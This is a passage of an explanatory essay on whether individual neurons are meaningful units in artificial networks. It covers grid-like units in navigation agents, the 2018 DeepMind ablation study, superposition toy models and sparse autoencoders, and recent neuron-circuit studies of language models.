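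The effect was small, at 0.38 standard deviations. Banino and colleagues attribute this to the agent's training, during which they repeatedly silenced a random fifth of the goal code so that the agent would not fail completely in the test. They also tested only the best-performing agent, so the 100 episodes show how reliable the effect is in that agent, not how common it is across agents. The patchy units had a similar number of active patches to the grid-like ones but may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly their activity varied.

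### Where do grid-like units come from?

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If learning to track position were enough to produce grid cells, that would suggest why animals have them. DeepMind (2018) presented the research as an example of its view that AI algorithms "can meaningfully approximate elements of the brain".

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged this claim by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. They varied the architecture, the training method and how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 for gridness. Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few passed this lenient test.

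Whether grid-like units emerged depended most on the form of the training target. They did not emerge when networks were trained to output position as coordinates, or as the activity of place cells that each fire in a simple bump around one spot. They did emerge with certain targets that had a ring of inhibition around the bump, a feature that Schaeffer and colleagues say real place cells lack.

Older, hand-built models of grid cells help to explain why the ring matters. In these models, cells that represent nearby places excite each other, while those slightly further apart inhibit each other. For two cells whose places are a distance d apart, the connection strength is

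f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²),

where the α terms set the strength of excitation and inhibition and the σ terms set their range. Any pattern of activity is a sum of waves. In a simplified version of the model, the wave that grows fastest has a frequency k given by

k² = [2/(σ_I² − σ_E²)] ln(α_Iσ_I³ / α_Eσ_E³).

If excitation and inhibition are equally strong and have ranges of 10 and 20 cm, the wavelength 2π/k is about 53 cm. Doubling both ranges doubles the wavelength. Without inhibition, the fastest-growing component has a frequency of zero, so activity is uniform and no grid forms.

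When a network trains on place-cell targets, the similarity between the targets for two places has much the same effect as f(d), so the choice of targets also influences the grid's spacing. In the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the spacing increased with the width of the target bumps, and nearly every network developed only one spacing. The brain has several, each about 1.2 to 1.5 times the next smaller one. When the team made the targets more realistic, with bumps of different sizes and several bumps per cell, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grid-like units disappeared.

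Several of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised came from a group at Stanford, which gave its own account in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford group also criticised the DeepMind result, finding that the units in Banino's network scored no higher for gridness than maps of smoothed random noise. Banino and colleagues had compared their units with scattered patches of activity, so whether a quarter of the units count as unusually grid-like depends on which kind of random map they are compared with. The DeepMind network also usually stopped tracking position when the simulated animal walked beyond the training arena.

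Sorscher and colleagues nevertheless defended a link between path integration and grid cells, provided that the targets have an inhibitory surround and the units' activations can't be negative. All three kinds of network they tested developed square grids when the targets were broad and had no surround. Adding the surround produced irregular patterns, and then ruling out negative activations produced regular hexagonal ones. However, one of the three networks did no path integration, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the pattern comes from the targets.

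The Stanford group also replied directly to the 2022 criticism. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answers that reply. By its account, the Stanford group took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning, and released code to show that simple bump-shaped targets can produce grids after all. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code produced square grids and relied on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training algorithm. Changing these settings removed the grids but left path integration intact.

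The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive the result is to the width of the targets. The reply reported stable results for widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tried 8 to 20 cm and found that grids often disappeared. They added that they objected to choosing implausible targets that produce grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration, and that they had never objected to tuning itself. A related workshop paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

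Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and interpreted this as a sign that grid coding is generally useful. Given the comparison with smoothed noise, it could also mean that the criteria for classifying a unit as a grid cell are too loose.

The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) gives path integration a larger role than Schaeffer and colleagues do. It reports that the demand for an efficient code of position can alone produce hexagonal grids, but their axes point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns them. It also notes that no trained model has reproduced the mechanism that hand-built models use to update position, which relies on cells tuned to both location and direction. Path integration may therefore shape grid cells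 without being sufficient to create them.

This dispute is about why the units arise. It doesn't undermine the silencing result, because an agent can use a unit that exists only because of a programmer's choice of target. But it does weaken the case for treating a unit's resemblance to a brain cell as evidence about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will represent round red objects somehow, but can spread this information over its units in many ways. They therefore expect networks and brains to match more often in what a population represents than in how single cells are tuned.

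Comparisons of populations can mislead as well. Nayebi and colleagues had used networks of this type to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the networks did almost as well as recordings from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled by this, because they had found few grid cells in such networks. They suggested that the best predictors were simply the networks whose activity varied in more directions, which gives a regression more to work with. Their measure of this was

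effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four directions with equal variance give 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. Networks with higher values did predict the mouse data better. The team called this preliminary evidence in 2022, but two other groups found the same relationship in studies of vision and hearing.

### A virtual rodent

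In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, based on measurements of laboratory animals. They trained a single network to control it in four tasks: jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. They made little attempt to find units that resemble known cells.

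The network had two main parts, a core that learned to predict future reward and policy layers that received the core's output and chose the movements. Merel and colleagues intended the project partly as a response to the microprocessor study. They argued that neuroscience's methods were designed for systems that sense and act, so a simulated animal tests them more fairly than a chip does. They also knew what each part of the network had learned to do, so they could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

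The team sorted the rodent's behaviour into 50 clusters, averaged each layer's activity within each cluster, and used CKA to compare the layers with descriptions of the movements. Activity in the core changed over seconds and differed greatly between tasks. Activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second and was more similar across tasks when the rodent performed the same behaviour, such as running. Even the layers closest to the simulated muscles had no strong explicit code for forces. These findings match the roles that training gave the two parts, but the distinction is coarse, and confirming it is a much weaker test than recovering the computation itself.

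Single units showed a kind of selectivity for time. Between the two taps, units in both parts reached their peak activity one after another, so each seemed tuned to its own moment in the interval. These sequences repeated reliably from one attempt to the next, which is stronger evidence than a plot of units sorted by peak time, because sorting produces a neat sequence even from random activity.

Merel and colleagues interpreted these sequences as a property of the whole population, without labelling individual units. They looked for planes in activation space where the network's state moves in a circle, and found slower rotations in the core than in the policy layers. The fastest rotation in the policy layers matched the speed of the rodent's running cycle.

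The team ranked individual units by how much their activity changed during a particular behaviour, such as a spinning jump, then silenced the top ones by fixing them at their average activation. Silencing 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted the jump. When the team silenced units in the core in a similar way, the rodent could still jump but sometimes missed its target.

That comparison shows a difference between layers, but not that units tuned to a behaviour matter more than their neighbours. Silencing any half of a layer might have disrupted the jump. The team did not test this by silencing an equal number of untuned units in the same layer, a control that Banino and colleagues had run on their agent.

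In a reverse experiment, Merel and colleagues overwrote the activity of units with the average pattern recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the rodent spin in the middle of another task, and it worked more reliably when they stimulated layers close to the motor output. Success also depended on the rodent's posture and what it was doing at the time.

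## How far did these results anticipate later doubts about single neurons?

In their 2018 ablation study, Morcos and colleagues directly tested whether selective units are especially important, and found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage from deleting it. Readers can also take the study as support for the claims that unselective units carry information and that the single neuron is the wrong thing to study, but Morcos and colleagues did not directly test either of these.

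Morcos and colleagues had less direct evidence that unselective units carry information. Deleting these units did as much damage as deleting selective ones, so the network must have been using them. Batch normalisation also made units less selective while raising their mutual information with the class. They described their result as consistent with earlier findings in neuroscience that cells with mixed selectivity can be informative.

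None of DeepMind's experiments tested whether the neuron is the wrong thing to study. The researchers defined a "single direction" to include combinations of units, and they disturbed random combinations by adding noise, but they measured selectivity and its relationship to importance only for individual units. The finding that confusing neurons matter as much as clear ones could reasonably lead someone to study the confusing neurons more closely, which is roughly what DeepMind's blog post recommended. The 2017 SVCCA study, in which 25 shared directions could replace a much larger number of units, was stronger evidence against relying on single neurons.

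### A neuron for cats and cars

The later doubts centred on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) called polysemantic neurons. The OpenAI team studied InceptionV1, an early version of the image classifier in DeepMind's shape-bias test. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team generated images that strongly activated this neuron and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property shared by cats and cars.

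Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

Olah and colleagues also found a case where the network seemed to create neurons that respond to unrelated things unnecessarily. In one layer, a neuron detected cars from windows above wheels. The next layer had no equivalent neuron and spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a picture, so later layers can usually distinguish which one a shared neuron has detected.

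A polysemantic neuron can score as highly selective on the 2018 index, so the 2018 result about unselective units is not a result about polysemantic neurons. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron fires equally for 15 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, covering several cats and several cars, and for nothing else. Its selectivity index is (1,000 − 15)/(1,000 + 15 − 2), or 0.97. A neuron that detects curves is easier to describe, but it might score close to zero, as an edge detector would.

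*Zoom In* was mainly a defence of studying networks neuron by neuron. Its most detailed example was a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. For example, as the team rotated a picture of a curve, one detector's response faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond. The weights feeding into each detector were arranged in the shape of a curve, and later neurons combined the detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals. The team also set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

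*Zoom In* (2020), which drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, argued that the typical neuron can be understood. But it proposed that the basic units of a network are features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction that is often, but not always, a single neuron. It called these claims speculative. None of its seven kinds of evidence measured how much accuracy a network loses when a neuron is removed, so it doesn't contradict DeepMind's 2018 finding that easily interpretable neurons are no more important to a network's accuracy than other neurons.

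### Three features in two neurons

Superposition was still a hypothesis in 2020. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to analyse completely. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and Olah was one of its members. Their simplest network compresses a list of features **x** into a shorter list **h** and then tries to recover the original:

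**h** = W**x**, **x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and **b** is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. In the artificial data, every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over the examples, where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters assign to feature i.

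When features are usually present, the network stores only the most important ones, up to the number of entries in **h**. When features are rare, it stores more of them in overlapping directions. Storing an extra feature reduces the error from leaving it out but creates interference, because each feature's representation is now slightly similar to the others. Without ReLU, the interference always outweighs this benefit, but a network with ReLU can remove negative interference.

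If three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. For example, A's direction could be (0, 1), B's (−0.87, −0.5) and C's (0.87, −0.5), with the constants in **b** set to zero. For now, we can call the two entries of **h** neurons. If only B is present, with a value of 1, the neurons' activations are −0.87 and −0.5. The network calculates each feature's output by multiplying these activations by the matching entries of that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C. ReLU changes the negative values to zero, so the network recovers B perfectly.

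| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Intact output | Output without neuron 1 | Output without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | A = 1 | A = 1 | nothing |
| B | −0.87 | −0.5 | B = 1 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 | B = 0.75 |
| C | 0.87 | −0.5 | C = 1 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 | C = 0.75 |

The arrangement fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, each output is only 0.5, and if all three are present, the activations cancel and the network outputs zero. If each feature independently appears in 5% of examples, two or more appear together in only 0.7%. If each appears in half of the examples, this happens half the time, so superposition is a poor strategy.

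Deleting neuron 1 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. Deleting neuron 2 removes A and weakens B and C, but B and C can still be told apart.

A class-selectivity score would not show most of this. Suppose each of the three features indicates a different class, A, B or C. The score requires activations that are never negative, so add 1 to both neurons, which the next layer can subtract. Neuron 1 then scores 0.53 and prefers C, and neuron 2 scores 0.60 and prefers A. The layer represents all three classes equally well, and deleting neuron 1 harms B exactly as much as C, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the layer has a moderately selective C unit and a moderately selective A unit.

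The score is even less informative when features cut across classes. If A, B and C are fur patterns, each equally common among cats, dogs and horses, then each neuron's average activation is the same for every class. Both neurons therefore score zero, even though deleting either one loses information about fur.

In this network, the effect of deleting a neuron also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the triangle by 45 degrees, so that A's direction is (0.71, 0.71), doesn't change the intact network's answers. But deleting neuron 1 now makes the network misclassify B as A, while C's output stays at 0.93. An experimenter who deleted one neuron at a time would therefore reach different conclusions about two networks that give the same answers when intact.

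In most hidden layers, the choice of axes is not arbitrary. If a layer applies ReLU to each neuron separately, rotating the axes changes what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for layers that have one. When they added ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons, features tended to line up with neurons. Some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, and sharing increased as the features became rarer.

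This is a reason to expect single units to be more meaningful than random directions, as the random-rotation test by Zhou's team had already suggested. *Network Dissection* also found that far fewer units matched a recognisable concept after a random rotation, although the layer still contained the same information. Single neurons can therefore be useful to study even if some features are spread over several of them.

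The toy networks do not explain the 2018 result about importance. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were moderately rare, the most important ones tended to get neurons of their own. If real networks did the same, deleting a single-feature neuron might do more damage than deleting a shared one. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their work would generalise to real networks.

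Superposition also goes further than mixed selectivity by storing more features than there are neurons, which makes some interference unavoidable when features occur together. The earlier example of an animal choosing left or right had no more variables than brain cells, and a weighted sum could recover each variable exactly.

### Looking for the features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without superposition, which is easy in toy examples but would probably make real networks perform worse. Another option was to train the network as usual and then search its activations for the feature directions.

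A sparse autoencoder does this with a second, small network. It takes the activations **h** of one layer and calculates

**f** = ReLU(W_e**h** + **b**_e), **ĥ** = W_d**f** + **b**_d,

where **f** usually has many more entries than **h**, and each column of W_d is a direction in the learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λΣᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the entries of **f** smaller.

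The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Both dictionaries can reconstruct B's activations perfectly, but the one whose directions match the neurons needs two entries, 0.87 and 0.5, which total 1.37. The one with the three true feature directions has a lower penalty because it needs only a single entry of 1.

In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture reported an early test in which an autoencoder, trained on artificial data with known features, learned directions almost identical to the true ones. Their first results on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or not trained for long enough. In 2023, Anthropic used the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* and, according to *What are polysemantic neurons*, reported that the learned features were easier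 to interpret than the original neurons.

A dictionary of features does not fully explain how a network works, because researchers also need to know how the features affect each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe a related problem, weight superposition, in which some apparent connections between features are only interference. They consider it a central obstacle to explaining a network's behaviour in general, though researchers can partly avoid it by explaining one example at a time.

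DeepMind's later interpretability team also studied learned features instead of single neurons. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's open language models. In March 2025 it reported a test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, in which classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Linear probes do not rely on single neurons either, because they use a weighted combination of all the activations they receive.

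### The explicit case against single neurons

Morcos stated the broader doubt more directly after leaving DeepMind. In their study of networks trained to have more or less selective neurons, Leavitt and Morcos called for more research on representations spread across neurons. They developed the argument in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, published later in the same year as *Zoom In*. They warned that striking pictures and intuitive stories had led researchers to believe untested claims.

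They used research on single neurons as one of two case studies. The other was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Some methods produced almost the same map after researchers randomized all the network's weights. The maps looked convincing because they highlighted edges, which people naturally notice.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, a picture of a neuron's preferred input can encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined job, and that the neuron is typical of the network. To illustrate how the first assumption can be wrong, they repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A search for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

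To show how to state a better hypothesis, they started with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they could exist without affecting the network's function. A better hypothesis predicts that deleting them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts that deleting a curve-selective neuron will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also predicts that if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, deleting a curve-selective combination will do more damage than deleting single neurons.

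This would have directly tested whether the neuron is the right thing to study, but Leavitt and Morcos did not carry it out. In the triangle, deleting A's direction removes A and leaves B and C at 0.75 regardless of rotation, whereas the effect of deleting a neuron depends on the rotation. The example also shows a difficulty with the proposal, because deleting exactly the right direction still weakens B and C.

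A fair comparison would need a further control. A single neuron is a special case of a weighted combination of neurons, so a search over all combinations will always find one at least as selective as the best neuron. Researchers would need to choose the combination using one set of images, measure the damage from removing it on another set, and compare that with the damage from removing neurons chosen equally carefully.

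Leavitt and Morcos listed *Zoom In* among works whose methods relied solely on visualisation or other qualitative evidence. That is a little unfair, since Olah and colleagues had also examined weights and built a replacement circuit by hand. *Zoom In* recommended falsifiable claims, and argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The two teams agreed more about that standard than about whether research into single neurons had met it.

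### Where the later doubts came from

The 2018 study came before most of this research but seems to have had little influence on it. *Zoom In* argues against a group of sceptical papers and cites the study as one of them, for its view that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones. *Zoom In* also says that many of these papers were more nuanced than their readers had realised. That is true of the 2018 study, which warned that it had not measured selectivity for features.

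Elhage and colleagues trace superposition to other sources. The earliest they knew of was work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models, by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a sum of directions, one for each meaning. Separately, researchers studying individual neurons had kept finding that unrelated things activated the same neuron.

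*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a similar history. In 2013, five years before the ablation study, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. This anticipated later doubts about single neurons more directly than the DeepMind result did, although later comparisons between units and random directions contradicted that finding. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues reported that many neurons in a family of language models were polysemantic, but that small groups of them could identify a concept cleanly.

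The DeepMind study only partly anticipated the later doubts. It gave an early experimental reason not to judge a network by its most easily described neurons. It didn't identify polysemantic neurons, explain why a neuron might respond to unrelated things, or propose a better unit of analysis. The 2018 experiments led to a general argument against focusing on single neurons mainly through Morcos's later work with Leavitt.

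DeepMind had a small part in the research on superposition. Tom McGrath, who later led the study of self-repair in language models, reproduced some of the main toy-network experiments and worked out an exact formula for the expected loss when two features share one neuron. The formula revealed something Elhage and colleagues had not expected: when both features are important and often present, the network can represent them in nearly the same direction, so that it can no longer distinguish them.

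## Do individual neurons matter in current models?

In current language models, a small group of neurons can control a specific behaviour, such as the choice between "is" and "are", although deleting any one neuron usually does little damage. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found such groups, after years in which most researchers studied learned features instead. Most of these studies chose neurons by estimating how much each one affects a prediction. Those that chose neurons by what they respond to, which is closer to what Morcos and colleagues measured in 2018, have had mixed results.

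### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The paper measures this preference as m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

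They were looking for a circuit, a small set of neurons that together produce the behaviour. To find it, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject had the other number, and estimated each neuron's effect as

effect ≈ (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a,

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations for the two versions and ∂m/∂a is how fast m changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and raising it by 1 raises m by 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.4. Researchers call such estimates attributions. Arora and colleagues averaged them over 300 pairs of sentences for each type of sentence, took the neurons with the highest averages, and tested them on 40 new pairs.

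The tests fix neurons at their average activation and compare m in four conditions:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)],

completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)].

Here "nothing" means that every neuron under study is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with nothing kept. If m is 4.8 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If m is 1.2 for everything except the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

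The completeness test detects when a circuit leaves out units that duplicate its function. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. But deleting either group leaves the behaviour intact, so the completeness score is also 1, which shows that a circuit containing only one group is incomplete.

A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons of this kind scored nearly perfectly on both tests. The true number may be lower, because the team counted the same neuron at two different words as two neurons. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many components. An older way of estimating effects had produced neuron circuits somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, so part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from the method used to find the circuits.

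Where the team measured the neurons made an even bigger difference. An MLP layer in this model first calculates 14,336 hidden activations, applying a non-linear function to each one separately. It then computes its outputs, which are weighted sums of these activations, and adds them to the model's running total. Earlier comparisons with learned features had used the outputs, but circuits built from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller. If one hidden neuron detects a plural subject, for example, the signal is a single number inside the layer, but it becomes a small change in each of thousands of outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that features line up with the hidden neurons because the hidden activations, unlike the outputs, have a privileged basis in the sense described earlier.

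The team also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named a different state's capital. Across 50 such questions, rescaling just one neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

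These results are compatible with the 2018 finding. Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their estimated effect on one behaviour, then confirmed the effect on new sentences. They did not measure how selective the neurons were, so their experiment can't show whether selectivity predicts importance. It does weaken the broader claim that individual neurons are the wrong units for studying a model's computations, at least for behaviours as regular as verb agreement. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

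### Groups whose members back each other up

The researchers who found the agreement circuit started with a behaviour they had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched the same model for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, whatever they do. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the predicted next word. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and clustered them into groups, which they call communities.

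They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. To measure how much an intervention changed the model's predictions, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next word before and after the intervention. If the model is certain of a word and an intervention lowers its probability to a half, D is about 0.7. Shilov and colleagues called a community necessary for a prediction if deleting it gave a D of at least 0.7. They called it sufficient if D stayed at or below 0.2 when they kept the community and deleted nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They also required that deleting nearly everything in those layers change the prediction, because otherwise any group would count as sufficient.

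One community consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", deleting these six neurons gave a median D of 4.99, while deleting six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The team then kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers: these six and four others that are active in a wide range of prompts. The median D was 0.053.

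Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons as voting redundantly, so that the prediction changes only when several are missing. Deleting neurons one at a time, as Morcos and colleagues did, would have made all six look unimportant. This is direct evidence that redundancy can hide the importance of a group, but it comes from a language model and doesn't show how much redundancy affected the 2018 measurements on image classifiers.

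Another community, of eight neurons, supports addition, and one of 21 neurons determines the ending of a number such as "22nd". When the team deleted those 21 neurons, the model continued "22" with "th". But communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. The remaining predictions may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the search may have missed some communities.

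Single units can be redundant even in a model designed to make them readable. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a language model with 125 million weights in which many MLP units calculate a simple logical combination. Given two numbers A and B between 0 and 1, a unit outputs either A × B, for "A and B", or A × (1 − B), for "A and not B". A few of the units were easy to describe, and each of these was redundant on its own, although the model did use the features they tracked. This is among the recent results closest to the 2018 finding, because it concerns single units and being easy to describe did not make a unit important.

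### Choosing neurons by their responses

In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for language-selective units with a localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find language-selective areas in brain scans. Deleting these units significantly impaired the models' performance on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025). *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes that these units form a language network. Setting units to zero can push a model's later activations outside their normal range. The localizer may also have picked out outlier neurons, whose deletion would damage the model for reasons unrelated to language.

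*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the method used to rank neurons affected which language seemed to have its own neurons, and how cleanly. It compared ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language with ranking them by their activation multiplied by its estimated effect on the loss. With the second method, deleting Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, but the matching result for English was less robust. Both methods supported only the weaker claim that most models have some neurons specific to a language.

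Neurons chosen by estimated effect can be very specialised. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest attributions for each of 46 tasks, in six models. Deleting the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% on average, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Deleting neurons important for physical reasoning instead led the models to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

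*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) deleted 5,228 neurons identified as key to grammatical categories, 1.1% of the model's total. This changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons was deleted in each layer. The result shows that these neurons influence grammar, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model became, because a change is not necessarily an error. For example, both a noun and an adjective can follow "the".

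Selecting units by response can also identify units that matter. In the study of grammatical agreement mentioned earlier, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, deleting the most responsive 1% of units did more damage than deleting random ones. Another result from the paper is closer to the 2018 finding. The same units responded much more consistently across sets of sentences for some grammatical phenomena than for others, but this consistency did not predict how much damage deleting the units would do.

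Responses were also an uneven guide in an audio model studied by Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* They scored each neuron's selectivity by the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is how often the neuron is active for class c, divided by the sum of its rates for all the classes. A neuron that is active only for jazz scores 0, and one that is equally active for ten musical genres scores 2.3. Low entropy therefore means high selectivity.

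The team zeroed out 26 neurons that were selective for both classical music and jazz, and measured how well a simple classifier could still recognise genres from the model's output. The main effect they report is that accuracy improved for two other genres, country and pop. In a test with emotional speech, they deleted 22 neurons selective for both anger and happiness, and accuracy fell for those two emotions. Deleting random neurons had no effect on genres and smaller, scattered effects on emotions. Selective neurons therefore influenced classification in both tests, but their selectivity predicted which classes would suffer in the emotion test and not in the genre test. Zhou's team had asked whether selectivity predicts this in image classifiers, which is a different question from whether selective neurons matter more overall.

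### A Sudoku model and a radar model

The most specialised neurons in this group of studies come from a small transformer trained to solve Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) searched the model's last MLP layer for neurons that respond when only one digit is still possible for a particular cell. For each neuron and cell, they took the average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted the highest average for any other number of possibilities. This difference met a cutoff of 3.0 for 91 of the layer's 3,456 neurons. Ten of the 81 cells had two such neurons, and the rest had one each.

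To test the neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. They fixed the one or two neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill at their average activation. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by about 0.7. Fixing just one or two neurons chosen by their responses thus had a large effect, which a reader of the 2018 result might not expect.

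The two results are compatible. The neurons hardly affect which digit the model ranks first for a cell, because they raise the scores of all nine digits by nearly the same amount, and earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases. Instead, they make the model fill that cell now. Without them, the model mostly shifts to the other cell on the board, which is also a correct move. The experiment measured the effect on one placement, not how many puzzles the damaged model could solve. It also did not compare these neurons with less selective ones, so it can't show whether selectivity predicts importance across the layer.

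A radar study, which cites Morcos and colleagues, tested the distinction between response and effect more directly. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that comes from overlapping echoes. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of such images. They gave it a clean and a noisy version of the same artificial scene and, while it processed the noisy one, replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the clean one. If r is the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene, then

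recovery = (r_restored − r_noisy) / (r_clean − r_noisy).

For example, if noise lowers r from 0.80 to 0.60 and restoring some neurons raises it to 0.70, the recovery is 50%.

Restoring the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse (−2.5% recovery). Restoring 64 neurons in the first MLP layer, chosen by attribution, recovered 44.1% on new scenes. The two sets did not overlap. When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 neurons but held the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

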